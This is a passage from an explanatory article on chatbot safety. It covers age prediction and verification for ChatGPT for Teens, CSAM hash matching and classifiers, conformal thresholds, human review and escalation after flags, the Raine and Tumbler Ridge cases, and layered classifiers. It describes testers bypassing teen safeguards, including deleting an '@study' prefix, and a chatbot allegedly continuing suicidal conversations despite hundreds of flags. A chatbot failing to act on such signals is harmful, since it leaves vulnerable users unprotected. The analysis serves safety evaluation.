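An operator can avoid some of these mistakes by replacing the classifier's guess with a verified fact. A protection is verified if it rests on evidence or a mechanism that someone can check without trusting the classifier, such as the date of birth on a passport or the absence of an image generator from the product. Verified protections can still fail, for instance when a teenager borrows a parent's passport, but a tester can usually predict how.

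Age and known illegal images can be verified because evidence about both exists outside the conversation. Many harms can't be checked this way. No document shows whether a user is suicidal, for example, so detecting self-harm will continue to depend on classifiers.

### Four kinds of evidence about age

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, restricts graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. These restrictions can protect only teenagers whose accounts OpenAI has classified as under 18.

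The easiest evidence to collect is the age a user states at sign-up. Asking for it requires little private information and excludes nobody, but the answer is unverified. Minors have more reason to lie than adults do, because claiming to be an adult gives them access to the unrestricted product. An operator can therefore act on a stated age below 18 but should be more doubtful about a higher one. OpenAI applies its teen protections automatically to anyone who gives an age under 18.

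For everyone else, OpenAI relies on age prediction, which estimates a user's age group from behaviour and account data. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) lists the model's inputs as how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. When the company isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it says it defaults to "a safer experience". Users don't have to do anything for age prediction to work, but the company has to analyse the behaviour of everyone who hasn't verified their age.

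The age classifier scores accounts and makes two kinds of error. It can miss a minor by treating them as an adult, or raise a false alarm by treating an adult as a minor. Its predictions can also change, so an account may move into the teen version of the chatbot after months in the adult one.

An adult in that position can correct the error through Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document, or both. An age estimated from a selfie is also a classifier's output. Suppose, for illustration, that these estimates follow a normal distribution around the true age, with a standard deviation of three years. A system that accepts anyone with an estimated age of 18 or older would then pass about 25% of 16-year-olds. Raising the minimum to 23 cuts that to about 1% but rejects 84% of 20-year-olds, so young adults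 are the most likely to need a document as well.

An identity document is the strongest of the four, because a government has recorded the date of birth. Persona also checks that the user's selfie matches the photo on the document, which makes a borrowed passport harder to use. The match can still be wrong, the document may be forged, and an adult can verify an account and then hand it to a child. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once its owner has verified, so a teenager who passes verification with an adult's help also avoids the check that might have flagged the account.

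Verification intrudes more on privacy than the other methods, though OpenAI limits the intrusion. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and users can cover the document's number before uploading it. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age prediction but not the image. Not everyone can verify. An adult whom the prediction has moved into the teen version can do so at any time, but some other accounts do not have the option. Someone without a suitable document must use the selfie, if their country allows it, or keep the teen restrictions.

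### Why verification doesn't catch the misses

In this arrangement, the prediction largely determines who has a reason to offer proof of age. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version wants to verify, while a teenager classified as an adult is not asked to and does not want to be. Verification therefore reduces false alarms but not the number of missed teenagers, even if the document check is always accurate.

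To catch minors whom the classifier mistakes for adults, a company would have to check everyone who claims to be an adult. For ChatGPT, that would mean asking hundreds of millions of people for an image of their face or a document. OpenAI's help page mentions notices that require verification, some with deadlines, but people can ordinarily decline to verify and keep using ChatGPT with teen protections.

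The best-known error rate comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* qualifies the figure with "at times" and includes an estimate of about 100 million users under 18 each week. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same rate without the qualification.

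Multiplying the two numbers gives 12 million unprotected minors a week, and that is probably too many. Teenagers who gave their real age at sign-up have the protections already, whatever the prediction would have been. The number affected is:

minors registered as adults × share of them that the prediction misses

If 70 million of the 100 million gave a true age and the prediction missed 12% of the other 30 million, 3.6 million minors would be using the adult version. The miss rate in that group could be higher than 12%, because stated age is one of the model's signals and a false date of birth pushes the estimate in the wrong direction. The total would reach 12 million only if the system missed 40% of the 30 million. Nobody outside OpenAI can determine the total without knowing how many teenagers lie about their age and how often the prediction catches those who do. The model may have improved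 since the Journal's report, but the help page says only that age prediction "is not perfect" and gives no error rates.

### Adults in the teen version

Evidence about the opposite error is mostly anecdotal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adult subscribers who were put under teen restrictions and resented having to hand over more personal information to remove them. "Great way to force people to upload selfies," one wrote on Reddit. These complaints show that the error happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

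If about 900 million of ChatGPT's weekly users are adults, each percentage point in the false-alarm rate puts 9 million of them in the teen version. With a 1% false-alarm rate and the invented figures above, the prediction would correctly flag 26.4 million minors registered as adults and wrongly flag 9 million adults, a precision of about 75%. This is far higher than the 12% in the earlier suicidal planning example, mainly because minors are much more common than people planning suicide.

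The mistakes probably affect some adults more than others. TechRadar suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions on subjects that interest teenagers may all make a user more likely to be classified as a minor. If so, a night-shift nurse or a maths teacher could be flagged repeatedly for reasons unrelated to age. These users benefit from being able to verify their age with a selfie or document, since after one successful check the system no longer has to estimate it.

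Placing a 13-year-old in the adult version removes every protection that depends on age, which is also more harmful than frustrating an adult by restricting some content. It therefore makes sense for OpenAI to prefer false alarms, provided the system behaves that way in practice.

### Testing whether the system notices a teenager

To test whether ChatGPT could detect children who claimed to be adults, testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, registered accounts as adults and then behaved like children. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that they sent about 1,000 prompts over a week about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts switched to the teen version. The institute's assessment rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s on this and several other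 grounds.

The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, beginning one reply with "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing," but the accounts remained classified as adult.

Age prediction scores accounts, so the sample size is the number of accounts, not the 1,000 prompts. With ten accounts, for example, ten failures would be consistent with a system that recognises up to 26% of such teenagers within a week. Testers posing as children may also behave differently from real children, particularly in when and how long they use the product. OpenAI disputed the assessment and said the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Media Rates ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk"* (2026).

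Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated default, which is to give users the safer version when information about them is incomplete. A model that needs months of behaviour to make a confident estimate has incomplete information about any new account. Fowler also points out that a week is a long time for a child to go without protections designed for children.

The failure to act on the stated age of 13 is more serious, because spotting it takes no subtle inference. The chatbot used the statement in a reply, but the part of the system that sets the account's age category did not act on it. A simple rule could apply the teen settings whenever a user says they are under 18, until they verify that they are an adult. Some adults would trigger this rule by writing a story in a child's voice or pasting in a pupil's essay, but verification is well suited to correcting such errors.

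### Known images and new images

Age checks verify a user's age, while hash matching checks whether a file's digital fingerprint matches that of a file already confirmed as illegal. Companies use hash matching mainly for child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends that developers use perceptual hash matching, which relies on fingerprints that stay similar after someone resizes or compresses an image. A cryptographic fingerprint, by contrast, changes completely if one pixel changes. The operator needs matching software, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, and a list of fingerprints from an organisation such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

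The reliability of a match depends on the people who reviewed the original file. In 2023 NCMEC hired the moderation company Concentrix to audit its list. The audit covered 325,885 videos and 213,037 images, according to Concentrix, whose moderators reviewed the files independently of NCMEC's staff. NCMEC reports that they confirmed 99.99% of the 538,922 files as abuse material, which leaves roughly 50 in doubt. Few reference labels for classifiers have had a similar independent check.

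The audit examined the list, but the matching step can also make errors. Software that tolerates small changes needs a limit on how much two matching fingerprints can differ, and if that limit is generous, the software will occasionally match unrelated pictures. Before serious consequences, such as a report to the authorities, a person should confirm that the uploaded file is the one on the list.

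The larger gap is material that is not on the list. ROOST, a non-profit that builds free safety tools, explains in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that newly made material cannot match any existing hash, and that sexual extortion and generative AI keep adding more of it. A chatbot that makes pictures can check users' uploads against the list, but the list is almost no help with the pictures it generates, because each one is new.

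A classifier has to cover the rest. In November 2026 OpenAI released one, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, that estimates whether an unfamiliar image is CSAM and separately flags images that may be AI-generated. Approved organisations can use it free. Developers who already use OpenAI's general moderation service still need a dedicated tool for images, because that service's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text.

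OpenAI estimated that, on images uploaded by users, its new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The company also said that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the first estimate. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and find the same 100, raising precision from 10% to 19%. If the old precision were 40%, it would rise to 77%. Neither statement includes the old tool's precision or the number of abusive images both tools missed.

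Three companies that tried the classifier early reported figures that look comparable but measure different things:

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material | Precision, above a high threshold |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | Precision combined with the company's rules on bans |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases with sexualised drawings or animations of children | Recall, for one kind of image |

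Even among fal's most confident flags, reviewers did not confirm 28%, so automatically reporting every flag to the police would be hard to justify. OpenAI gives access only to organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

The classifier also protects some children less well than others. It flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, according to *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026). It therefore missed 38.7% of the images tagged as showing Black children, about two and a half to four times the miss rates for the other groups (9.7% to 15.5%). ROOST adds that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

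Once an image is on the list, there is no similar reason for fingerprint matching to work less well for Black children. But someone has to find an image before it can be listed, and classifiers increasingly help with that. If classifiers miss some children more often, those children could end up under-represented on the lists.

These figures are public only because OpenAI published a model card, a document that describes how a model was built, how it performs and where it is weak. Rodriguez and colleagues describe it as the first for a classifier of this kind, so nobody can tell whether competing tools are fairer. Outsiders can't easily test them because possessing the test material is a crime in most countries. OpenAI notes that the law even prevents companies from testing their own models with simulated abuse images. Buyers therefore have to take much more on trust than they would with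 a self-harm classifier, which they can test on invented messages.

Hash matching requires less trust, but the company must scan every upload. Staff do not have to look at files that do not match. Small developers have also struggled to get the software and the hash lists, which is why ROOST offers matching, review and reporting in one free package.

### Fixed rules and features left out

A chatbot that cannot produce images does not need a classifier to screen image output. Anyone can confirm this limit by examining the product, and users cannot bypass it, however they word their prompts.

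ChatGPT's image generator shows how much work it takes to moderate a product that isn't limited to text. It relies on text and image classifiers, a reasoning model that applies safety policies, and a monitor that checks each finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI says it has kept improving this system since it first released image generation in GPT-4o. Every part of the system can make mistakes that are impossible in a text-only product.

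OpenAI planned an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica but, at launch, not generate erotic images, voice or video. In early March 2026, the company postponed the whole feature, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems. The delay protected teenagers whom age prediction had wrongly classed as adults more reliably than a better classification threshold could have, because they could not use a feature that had not been released.

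Leaving a feature out can fail in ways that are harder to notice. A chatbot with no image generator may still write code that draws a picture, or connect to another service that makes one. A later update may add an image generator without anyone reconsidering whether the chatbot needs a classifier. Leaving the feature out also withholds it from everyone, including the many people who wanted pictures for harmless reasons.

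Fixed rules are less drastic. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and that rule depends on a clock rather than a judgement about the conversation. An operator could also keep a helpline link on the screen at all times, so that people at risk would have it even if the classifier missed them. People may stop noticing a link that never changes, so it works best alongside a banner that appears when the classifier detects something.

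Users can bypass a rule if the product enforces it somewhere they can change. ChatGPT for Teens also has Study Hours, when it is supposed to guide pupils through problems without giving the answers. It applied this rule by adding the prefix "@study" to their prompts, and Fowler reports that a teenager could bypass it by deleting the prefix. A setting on the company's servers that users couldn't change would not have had this weakness. Testers should try to get round each rule from an ordinary account, because users may be able to bypass rules that sound absolute in an announcement.

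Many fixed rules also depend on a guess made earlier. Quiet hours don't protect a teenager who opens a second account and registers as an adult. "No sexual role play for minors" is an exact rule, but it applies only to the minors the system has identified. The operator has to trace each rule back to the information that triggers it, and rely on the rule only as far as that information is reliable.

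### A guaranteed limit on false alarms

When a classifier is unavoidable, statistical methods can provide a firmer basis for its threshold than good results on a test set. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) uses one such method, conformal prediction, to cap the share of harmless items that a classifier flags. The method works for any classifier that produces a score, even if the scores are badly calibrated as probabilities.

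The operator proceeds as follows:

1. Stop changing the classifier, including its prompt.
2. Collect *n* items that people have confirmed as harmless, none of them used to train or tune it.
3. Score all *n* items.
4. For each new item, count how many of the harmless ones scored at least as high. Call this number *k*.
5. Calculate *p* = (1 + *k*) ÷ (*n* + 1), and flag the item if *p* is no higher than the chosen cap.

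Bista and colleagues used 2,000 harmless emails and capped the chance of flagging a harmless email at 1%. Their rule flags an email only if at most 19 of the 2,000 scored at least as high. If a new harmless email is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the ranking, its chance of landing in the top 20 is 20 ÷ 2,001, or just under 1%. Tied scores can only make the rule stricter.

A *p* of 0.01 means that about 1% of harmless items look at least this suspicious. It does not mean that the item has a 99% chance of being harmful, because that chance also depends on how common harmful items are.

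The size of the harmless sample limits how low the cap can go, because *p* cannot be smaller than 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). A cap of 1% requires at least 99 examples, and 0.1% requires 999. To meet the earlier example's limit of one false alarm per 740 harmless users, the operator would need around 740 confirmed harmless users before the method could flag anybody. The guarantee is an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn, so one unlucky sample can give a threshold whose false-alarm rate exceeds the cap. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 examples for this reason.

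The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which here means that future harmless items come from the same mix as the harmless sample. When the researchers set one classifier's threshold on emails from the company Enron and tested it on emails from another collection, it flagged 2.1% of harmless messages instead of 1%. The thresholds described earlier drifted between WildChat and LMSYS-Chat for the same reason. Bista and colleagues show that if the two mixes differ by ε in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of items), the cap rises from α to at most α + ε. A difference of five percentage points could therefore raise a 1% cap to 6%.

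A chatbot's traffic changes all the time, for example when schools reopen or a new film about suicide comes out. Many of the items that people have confirmed as harmless were included because an earlier system cleared them or sent them for review, so they are not a random sample. The cap applies to harmless items as a whole, so the overall rate could be 1% while the rate for people who write about being trans is 10%.

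Above all, the cap does nothing to limit misses. Bista and colleagues applied it to three classifiers and compared the results with an ordinary threshold, tuned on a validation set to give the same 1%:

| Classifier | Distinct scores | False alarms, ordinary threshold | Recall, ordinary threshold | False alarms, conformal threshold | Recall, conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
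| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

All three conformal thresholds met the guarantee of wrongly flagging at most 1% of wanted emails. The guarantee doesn't limit how many unwanted emails a classifier misses, so a classifier that never flags anything would also meet it. One classifier missed 0.5% of unwanted emails and another missed 43.6%.

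GPT-4o did so badly partly because it gave only ten different scores. Emails with the same score get the same decision, so there were few thresholds to choose from. Near the cap on false alarms, one threshold gave a false-alarm rate of 0.1% with 56.4% recall, and the next gave 1.5% with 88.7% recall, which exceeded the cap. Averaging three varied runs produced 105 different scores and raised recall to 73.2%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. An operator who prompts a general model for a score should therefore check how many different values it uses.

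These numbers do not predict how well a classifier would work for a chatbot, because the data were emails, most of the unwanted ones were spam rather than fraud, and the BERT model had trained on the same collections. Newer models have also long since replaced the two general models. The results still show that a vendor can truthfully advertise a mathematical guarantee for a classifier that misses nearly half of what it should catch.

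An operator could reverse the method by calibrating on confirmed harmful cases, which would cap the rate of misses but not the rate of false alarms. A 1% cap would need at least 99 harmful cases that resemble future ones. But like any test set gathered from earlier flags, the confirmed cases would include few people who write about their distress indirectly, and the cap could fail for them.

### Protections ordered by what they establish

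The protections near the top of this table rely least on estimates. The classifier for text or new images ranks above stated age because it at least examines the content, while a stated adult age depends only on the user's word.

| Protection | What it establishes | What can still go wrong | Cost in privacy and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent feature | The product cannot produce this kind of output | Another feature does the same job, or an update adds it | No personal data, but everyone loses the feature |
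| Fixed rule enforced on the company's servers | The same conditions always lead to the same action | The user opens another account, or a wrong guess leaves the rule switched off | Little data, but no exceptions for harmless cases |
| Hash match | The file closely matches one that people confirmed as illegal | New material never matches, and unrelated files occasionally do | A scan of every upload, and access to restricted lists |
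| Identity document with a face match | A government recorded this date of birth, and the user resembles the photo | Forgery, a false match, or an adult handing over the account | Sensitive documents, and exclusion of people without them |
| Conformal threshold | Average false alarms stay under a cap if harmless traffic keeps the same mix | Any number of misses, and higher rates for some groups | People must read and confirm harmless examples |
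| Selfie estimate | The face appears to be above a certain age | Errors near 18, or somebody else's face | A face image and a working camera |
| Age prediction | The account's behaviour resembles that of an adult or a minor | Minors treated as adults, and adults as minors | Analysis of behaviour across accounts |
| Classifier for text or new images | The content resembles examples that people labelled as harmful | Misses and false alarms, often concentrated on certain groups | Automated reading of content, and human review of flags |
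| Stated adult age | The user entered this date of birth | Any teenager can lie | Almost none |

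## Deciding what happens after a flag

A correct flag protects people only if it triggers a suitable action. In the earlier example of a million users, only 12% of flags were correct, so an operator that responded to every flag would reach about seven wrongly flagged users for each correctly flagged one.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the action. The reasoning is the same as for setting a threshold: if acting on a correct flag does an amount of good *B*, and acting on a false alarm does an amount of harm *C*, the action is worthwhile when precision is above

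*C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If the good is 99 times the harm, a precision of 1% is enough. If they are equal, at least half the flags have to be correct. The figures below are rough judgements for suicide risk, and an operator could defend others:

| Action | What a false alarm costs | Precision needed | Is 12% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline text | A banner to dismiss | 1% | Yes |
| More careful model | Slower, more guarded replies | 5% | Yes |
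| Ending the chat | A lost conversation | 50% | No |
| Human review | A stranger reads private messages | 10% | Barely |
| Alert to a parent or trusted contact | A frightened family and a loss of trust | 75% | No |
| Call to the police | Officers at the door, perhaps an arrest | 95% | No |

### From a helpline to the police

A chatbot can show helpline text on weak evidence because an unneeded message does little harm, but people who see it often may stop reading it. Passing the conversation to a more careful model, as OpenAI announced in 2025, doesn't depend on the user noticing anything. It takes computing power and helps only if the second model handles such conversations better.

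Ending the chat is harder to judge. It stops a chatbot from giving more bad answers, but it may also leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. In that case *B* is negative, and ending the chat would be wrong even if every flag were correct. The argument for ending it is stronger when the danger is to someone else. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). This will presumably end some crime writers' chats too.

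If the classifier alerted parents directly, about seven of every eight alerts would be false alarms that frightened a family. OpenAI instead uses trained staff to review possible signs of acute distress before it notifies a linked parent, and it shares only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe. Even a correct alert can do harm if the parent is causing the distress. The alert also has to arrive in time, and only testing the finished product can show whether it does.

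Calling the police requires stronger evidence than any other response to a flag because the user can't undo it. OpenAI reserves these calls for threats to others, where a correct call protects the person threatened but a mistaken one harms the user.

An operator can combine several of these actions, with a low threshold for the helpline and a higher one, plus human review, for an alert. It also needs a rule for cases where flags continue after the mild action.

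### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. It also alleges that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

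In its answer to the suit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Both figures can be right. If they are, the system repeatedly took its mildest action as the danger grew and never took a stronger one. Another suggestion to seek help is unlikely to work after so many have failed.

A score above 90% may not mean a 90% chance of danger, and one message with that score could come from a short story. Twenty-three such messages from one account are much stronger evidence, but they are not independent, since a single long story could produce them all. A rule based on repeated flags also has to account for how much someone writes. The complaint alleges that Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per message, that would produce four or five false flags a week. More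 than 20 would still stand out and justify having a person read the conversation.

The complaint also alleges that his last photograph, which showed a noose, scored 0% for self-harm. If so, the classifier missed the most urgent item, and a system that acted only on the latest score would have done nothing. If the account had already been under closer supervision, the response would not have depended on that score.

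According to the complaint, OpenAI's documentation lists an accuracy of up to 99.8% on self-harm for its moderation service. Even if it were exact, that figure would be little evidence that the service protects users. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, so a classifier that flagged nothing would be 99.95% accurate.

The family argues that OpenAI could have intervened, because ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted books and for pictures of a public figure. Those refusals show that the company could block a reply. They are weaker evidence that ending the conversations would have helped, because ending a conversation about suicide could leave the user alone in a crisis, a risk that doesn't arise when ChatGPT refuses to reproduce a book. In its complaint, the family objects to a May 2024 instruction that told ChatGPT never to "change or quit the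 conversation" when users discussed suicide. But an operator could keep that rule and still send the conversation to a reviewer or alert a parent.

### Tumbler Ridge

The dispute in the Raine case is about a system that allegedly took no strong action. OpenAI did take strong action in the case of Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, but it was not enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols* recounts that the company's automated system detected Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, and that staff reviewed the conversations and closed the account in June 2025 but decided not to contact the police. Van Rootselaar killed eight people in February 2026.

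The classifier had correctly flagged the account. Whether OpenAI then called the police depended on its standard for doing so, which *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The shooting came about eight months after the ban, so even a careful reviewer might have concluded in June that no harm was imminent.

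Closing the account didn't keep the user off ChatGPT either. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that Van Rootselaar had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public.

The letter also describes how the referral rules changed. OpenAI still looks for an imminent and credible risk, but a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under the new rules. The company also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact, improve its detection of returning users and periodically check its classifiers' thresholds for violence.

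The timing of the rule change matters. If the looser rules were in force before February, applying them to accounts that OpenAI had already closed might have led to a referral before the shooting. The letter dates the work with experts to "several months ago", and Global News reported that OpenAI did not answer when asked for the exact date. The minister said that OpenAI would now recheck earlier cases, but the company did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Any operator that loosens its criteria should recheck its old flags, because they may include people whom the previous rule missed.

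British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to warn the police. Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that the claims are untested and that no court has applied a duty to warn to an AI company. OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the shooting, as The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

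The looser rules will also produce more mistaken referrals, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many. The company made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI didn't disclose figures for earlier quarters or how many arrests or charges followed. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, so it referred about one in every five million. That low rate could mean that OpenAI is careful or that it misses most dangerous cases.

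In an earlier referral, OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the FBI passed the report to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son, Rijo reports. His lawyer says that he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If the lawyer is right about the replies, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or had been playing a part in a story. A referral should include both sides of the conversation.

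A classifier and a human reviewer can both be right that someone is describing an attack, even though very few of the people who write such things would ever carry one out. Precision can therefore be 95% when measured against the text but below 1% when measured against later violence. No company has published the second figure, which is the one that matters for *B* and for judging whether preventing one massacre would justify thousands of mistaken calls.

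### What human reviewers can handle

Human review makes the severe actions possible because it can raise precision before anything irreversible happens, but it is slow. If reading a flagged conversation takes five minutes, the 11,335 flags in the example take 945 hours a week, or 24 full-time reviewers for every million users. A service with a billion users would need about 24,000.

A review team that is slightly too small falls further behind every week. Twenty reviewers could read 9,600 of the 11,335 conversations flagged each week. After ten weeks, 17,350 conversations would be waiting, and a newly flagged one at the back of the queue would wait nearly two weeks for review.

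*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) proposes three ways for a language model to shorten such queues. The model can take out items that are probably harmless, move severe ones to the front or act on them without a person, and send an item to another reviewer when it disagrees with the first. Acting without a person makes sense when the action is showing the user a helpline, but it would remove the only check on a call to the police.

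Delays occur even in apparently serious cases. One Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, more than three and a half days later, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said the process had worked as intended. The man said he had been joking, and as of early September the police had not arrested him. The delay did no harm this time, but some emergencies can't wait that long, so OpenAI aims to review trusted-contact cases within an hour.

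Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they recognise 90% of the people at risk and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms:

| Stage | People at risk | Others | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| One reviewer confirms | 1,215 | 499 | 71% |
| A second reviewer also confirms | 1,094 | 25 | 98% |

By the rough standard above, one reviewer is nearly enough to justify alerting a trusted contact, and two are enough to justify alerting the police. But adding the second reviewer reduces overall recall to 73%. The calculation also assumes that the two reviewers make independent mistakes. They read the same text and follow the same guidelines, so the real precision would be lower. The clinicians in the VERA-MH study had trained together and still disagreed on a quarter of the items.

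Review reduces users' privacy even when it leads to no action. In the example, staff open the conversations of 9,985 people per million who showed no sign of planning suicide. OpenAI reduces the risk of a leak by limiting what its reviewers can see, having them work in secure systems and binding them to confidentiality. Users can also appeal against a ban. But a stranger has still read the conversation, and people who expect this may stop telling the chatbot about the thoughts the classifier is meant to find.

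### Learning which cases to send to a person

A reviewer's time is best spent where the classifier is likely to be wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model to find those cases. In their system:

1. A general language model classifies an item with one of four answers: harmful, harmless, not enough evidence, or not settled by the policy.
2. A simple regression model estimates the chance that this answer is right. Its inputs are the probabilities of the answers, the language model's stated confidence, and whether it chose one of the two inconclusive answers.
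3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the item goes to a person.

The reason an answer is inconclusive can also determine who should review the message. The question about the dog doesn't provide enough evidence to decide, so it should go to an experienced reviewer who can read the rest of the conversation. The message about the brother's guitar may reveal a gap in a policy that covers only the speaker, so it should go to whoever writes the policy.

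Bachar and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's public moderation dataset. GPT-4o mini made 150 errors in about 900 decisions. The best standard measure of confidence, the gap between the two most probable answers, gave this comparison (the numbers of errors caught follow from the published F1 scores):

| Method | Items sent to a person | Errors caught, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the top two answers | 331 | 117 |
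| Learned escalation | 148 | 105 |

Learned escalation caught nearly as many errors as the standard measure with fewer than half the reviews. The paper reports that this cut costs by 71%, from $132 to $38, but its formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, first by removing it from the missed errors and then by subtracting it as a saving. If the benefit is counted once, at the paper's ratio of review cost to error cost, learned escalation costs about $118 and the standard measure $207. Trusting GPT-4o mini with no review costs $127. Learned escalation is therefore clearly better than the standard measure, but it saves little compared with no review.

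That is partly because the researchers based the cost of an error on lost business and set it at only about one and a half times the cost of a review. Missing a suicidal user is far more serious. The standard measure caught 12 more errors but required 183 more reviews, so at these settings it is the better choice if catching one more error justifies more than about 15 reviews. An operator could instead set the learned model to send more items to human reviewers, which would probably catch more errors than the standard measure for the same amount of reviewing.

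The gains were less consistent on 1,500 short videos in twelve languages. Reviews for GPT-4o mini fell from 107 to 80 and the cost fell too, but two of the open models, Qwen3-14B and a small Llama, showed no saving over the standard measure. The method also needs decisions that people have already labelled, and it ranks items by how likely the classifier is to be wrong, regardless of how bad the error would be. Its main advantage over a queue of flags is that it can send reviewers items the classifier passed as harmless, so they can catch misses as well as false alarms.

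### Layers that share mistakes

Operators can also reduce misses by adding a second classifier and acting if either one flags. If each misses 10% of harmful cases and their errors are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, which is 15 of the 1,500 people at risk in the example.

Errors are seldom independent, because classifiers often learn from similar data and struggle with the same indirect language. Suppose the second classifier misses 10% of cases overall but 60% of those the first one missed. Together they miss 6%, or 90 people. The second classifier's overall miss rate is 10% whether the pair misses 15 people or 90, so a vendor can report that rate accurately without the buyer learning which to expect.

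The useful figure is how often the second classifier misses harmful cases that the first one also misses. Measuring it takes many cases. A test with 300 harmful cases yields only about 30 that the first classifier misses. Even if the second catches all 30, its true miss rate on such cases could be as high as 9.5%.

Adding layers in this way also adds false alarms. If each classifier independently flags 1% of harmless users, the pair flags almost 2%, and precision in the example falls from 12% to 7%. Requiring both to agree, as in the earlier second-check example, reduces false alarms but adds misses. Human review of only flagged conversations has the same effect, since the reviewer never sees the users the classifier missed.

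A second layer is more likely to catch what the first one missed if it uses different information. For example, one classifier might score each message while another reads the account's recent history. In the audit of Ash, the chatbot caught most of what its classifier missed, so the two evidently failed on different cases. By contrast, the monitors that mostly caught requests the chatbot already refused would do well when tested alone but add much less to the finished product.

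### What the law requires after a sign of suicide risk

California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions require only the mildest of these actions, referring the user to a crisis service. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and, on detection, refers the user to a service such as the 988 hotline. California's law, in force since January 2026, bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service when a user expresses thoughts of either, and the operator must publish the protocol on its website.

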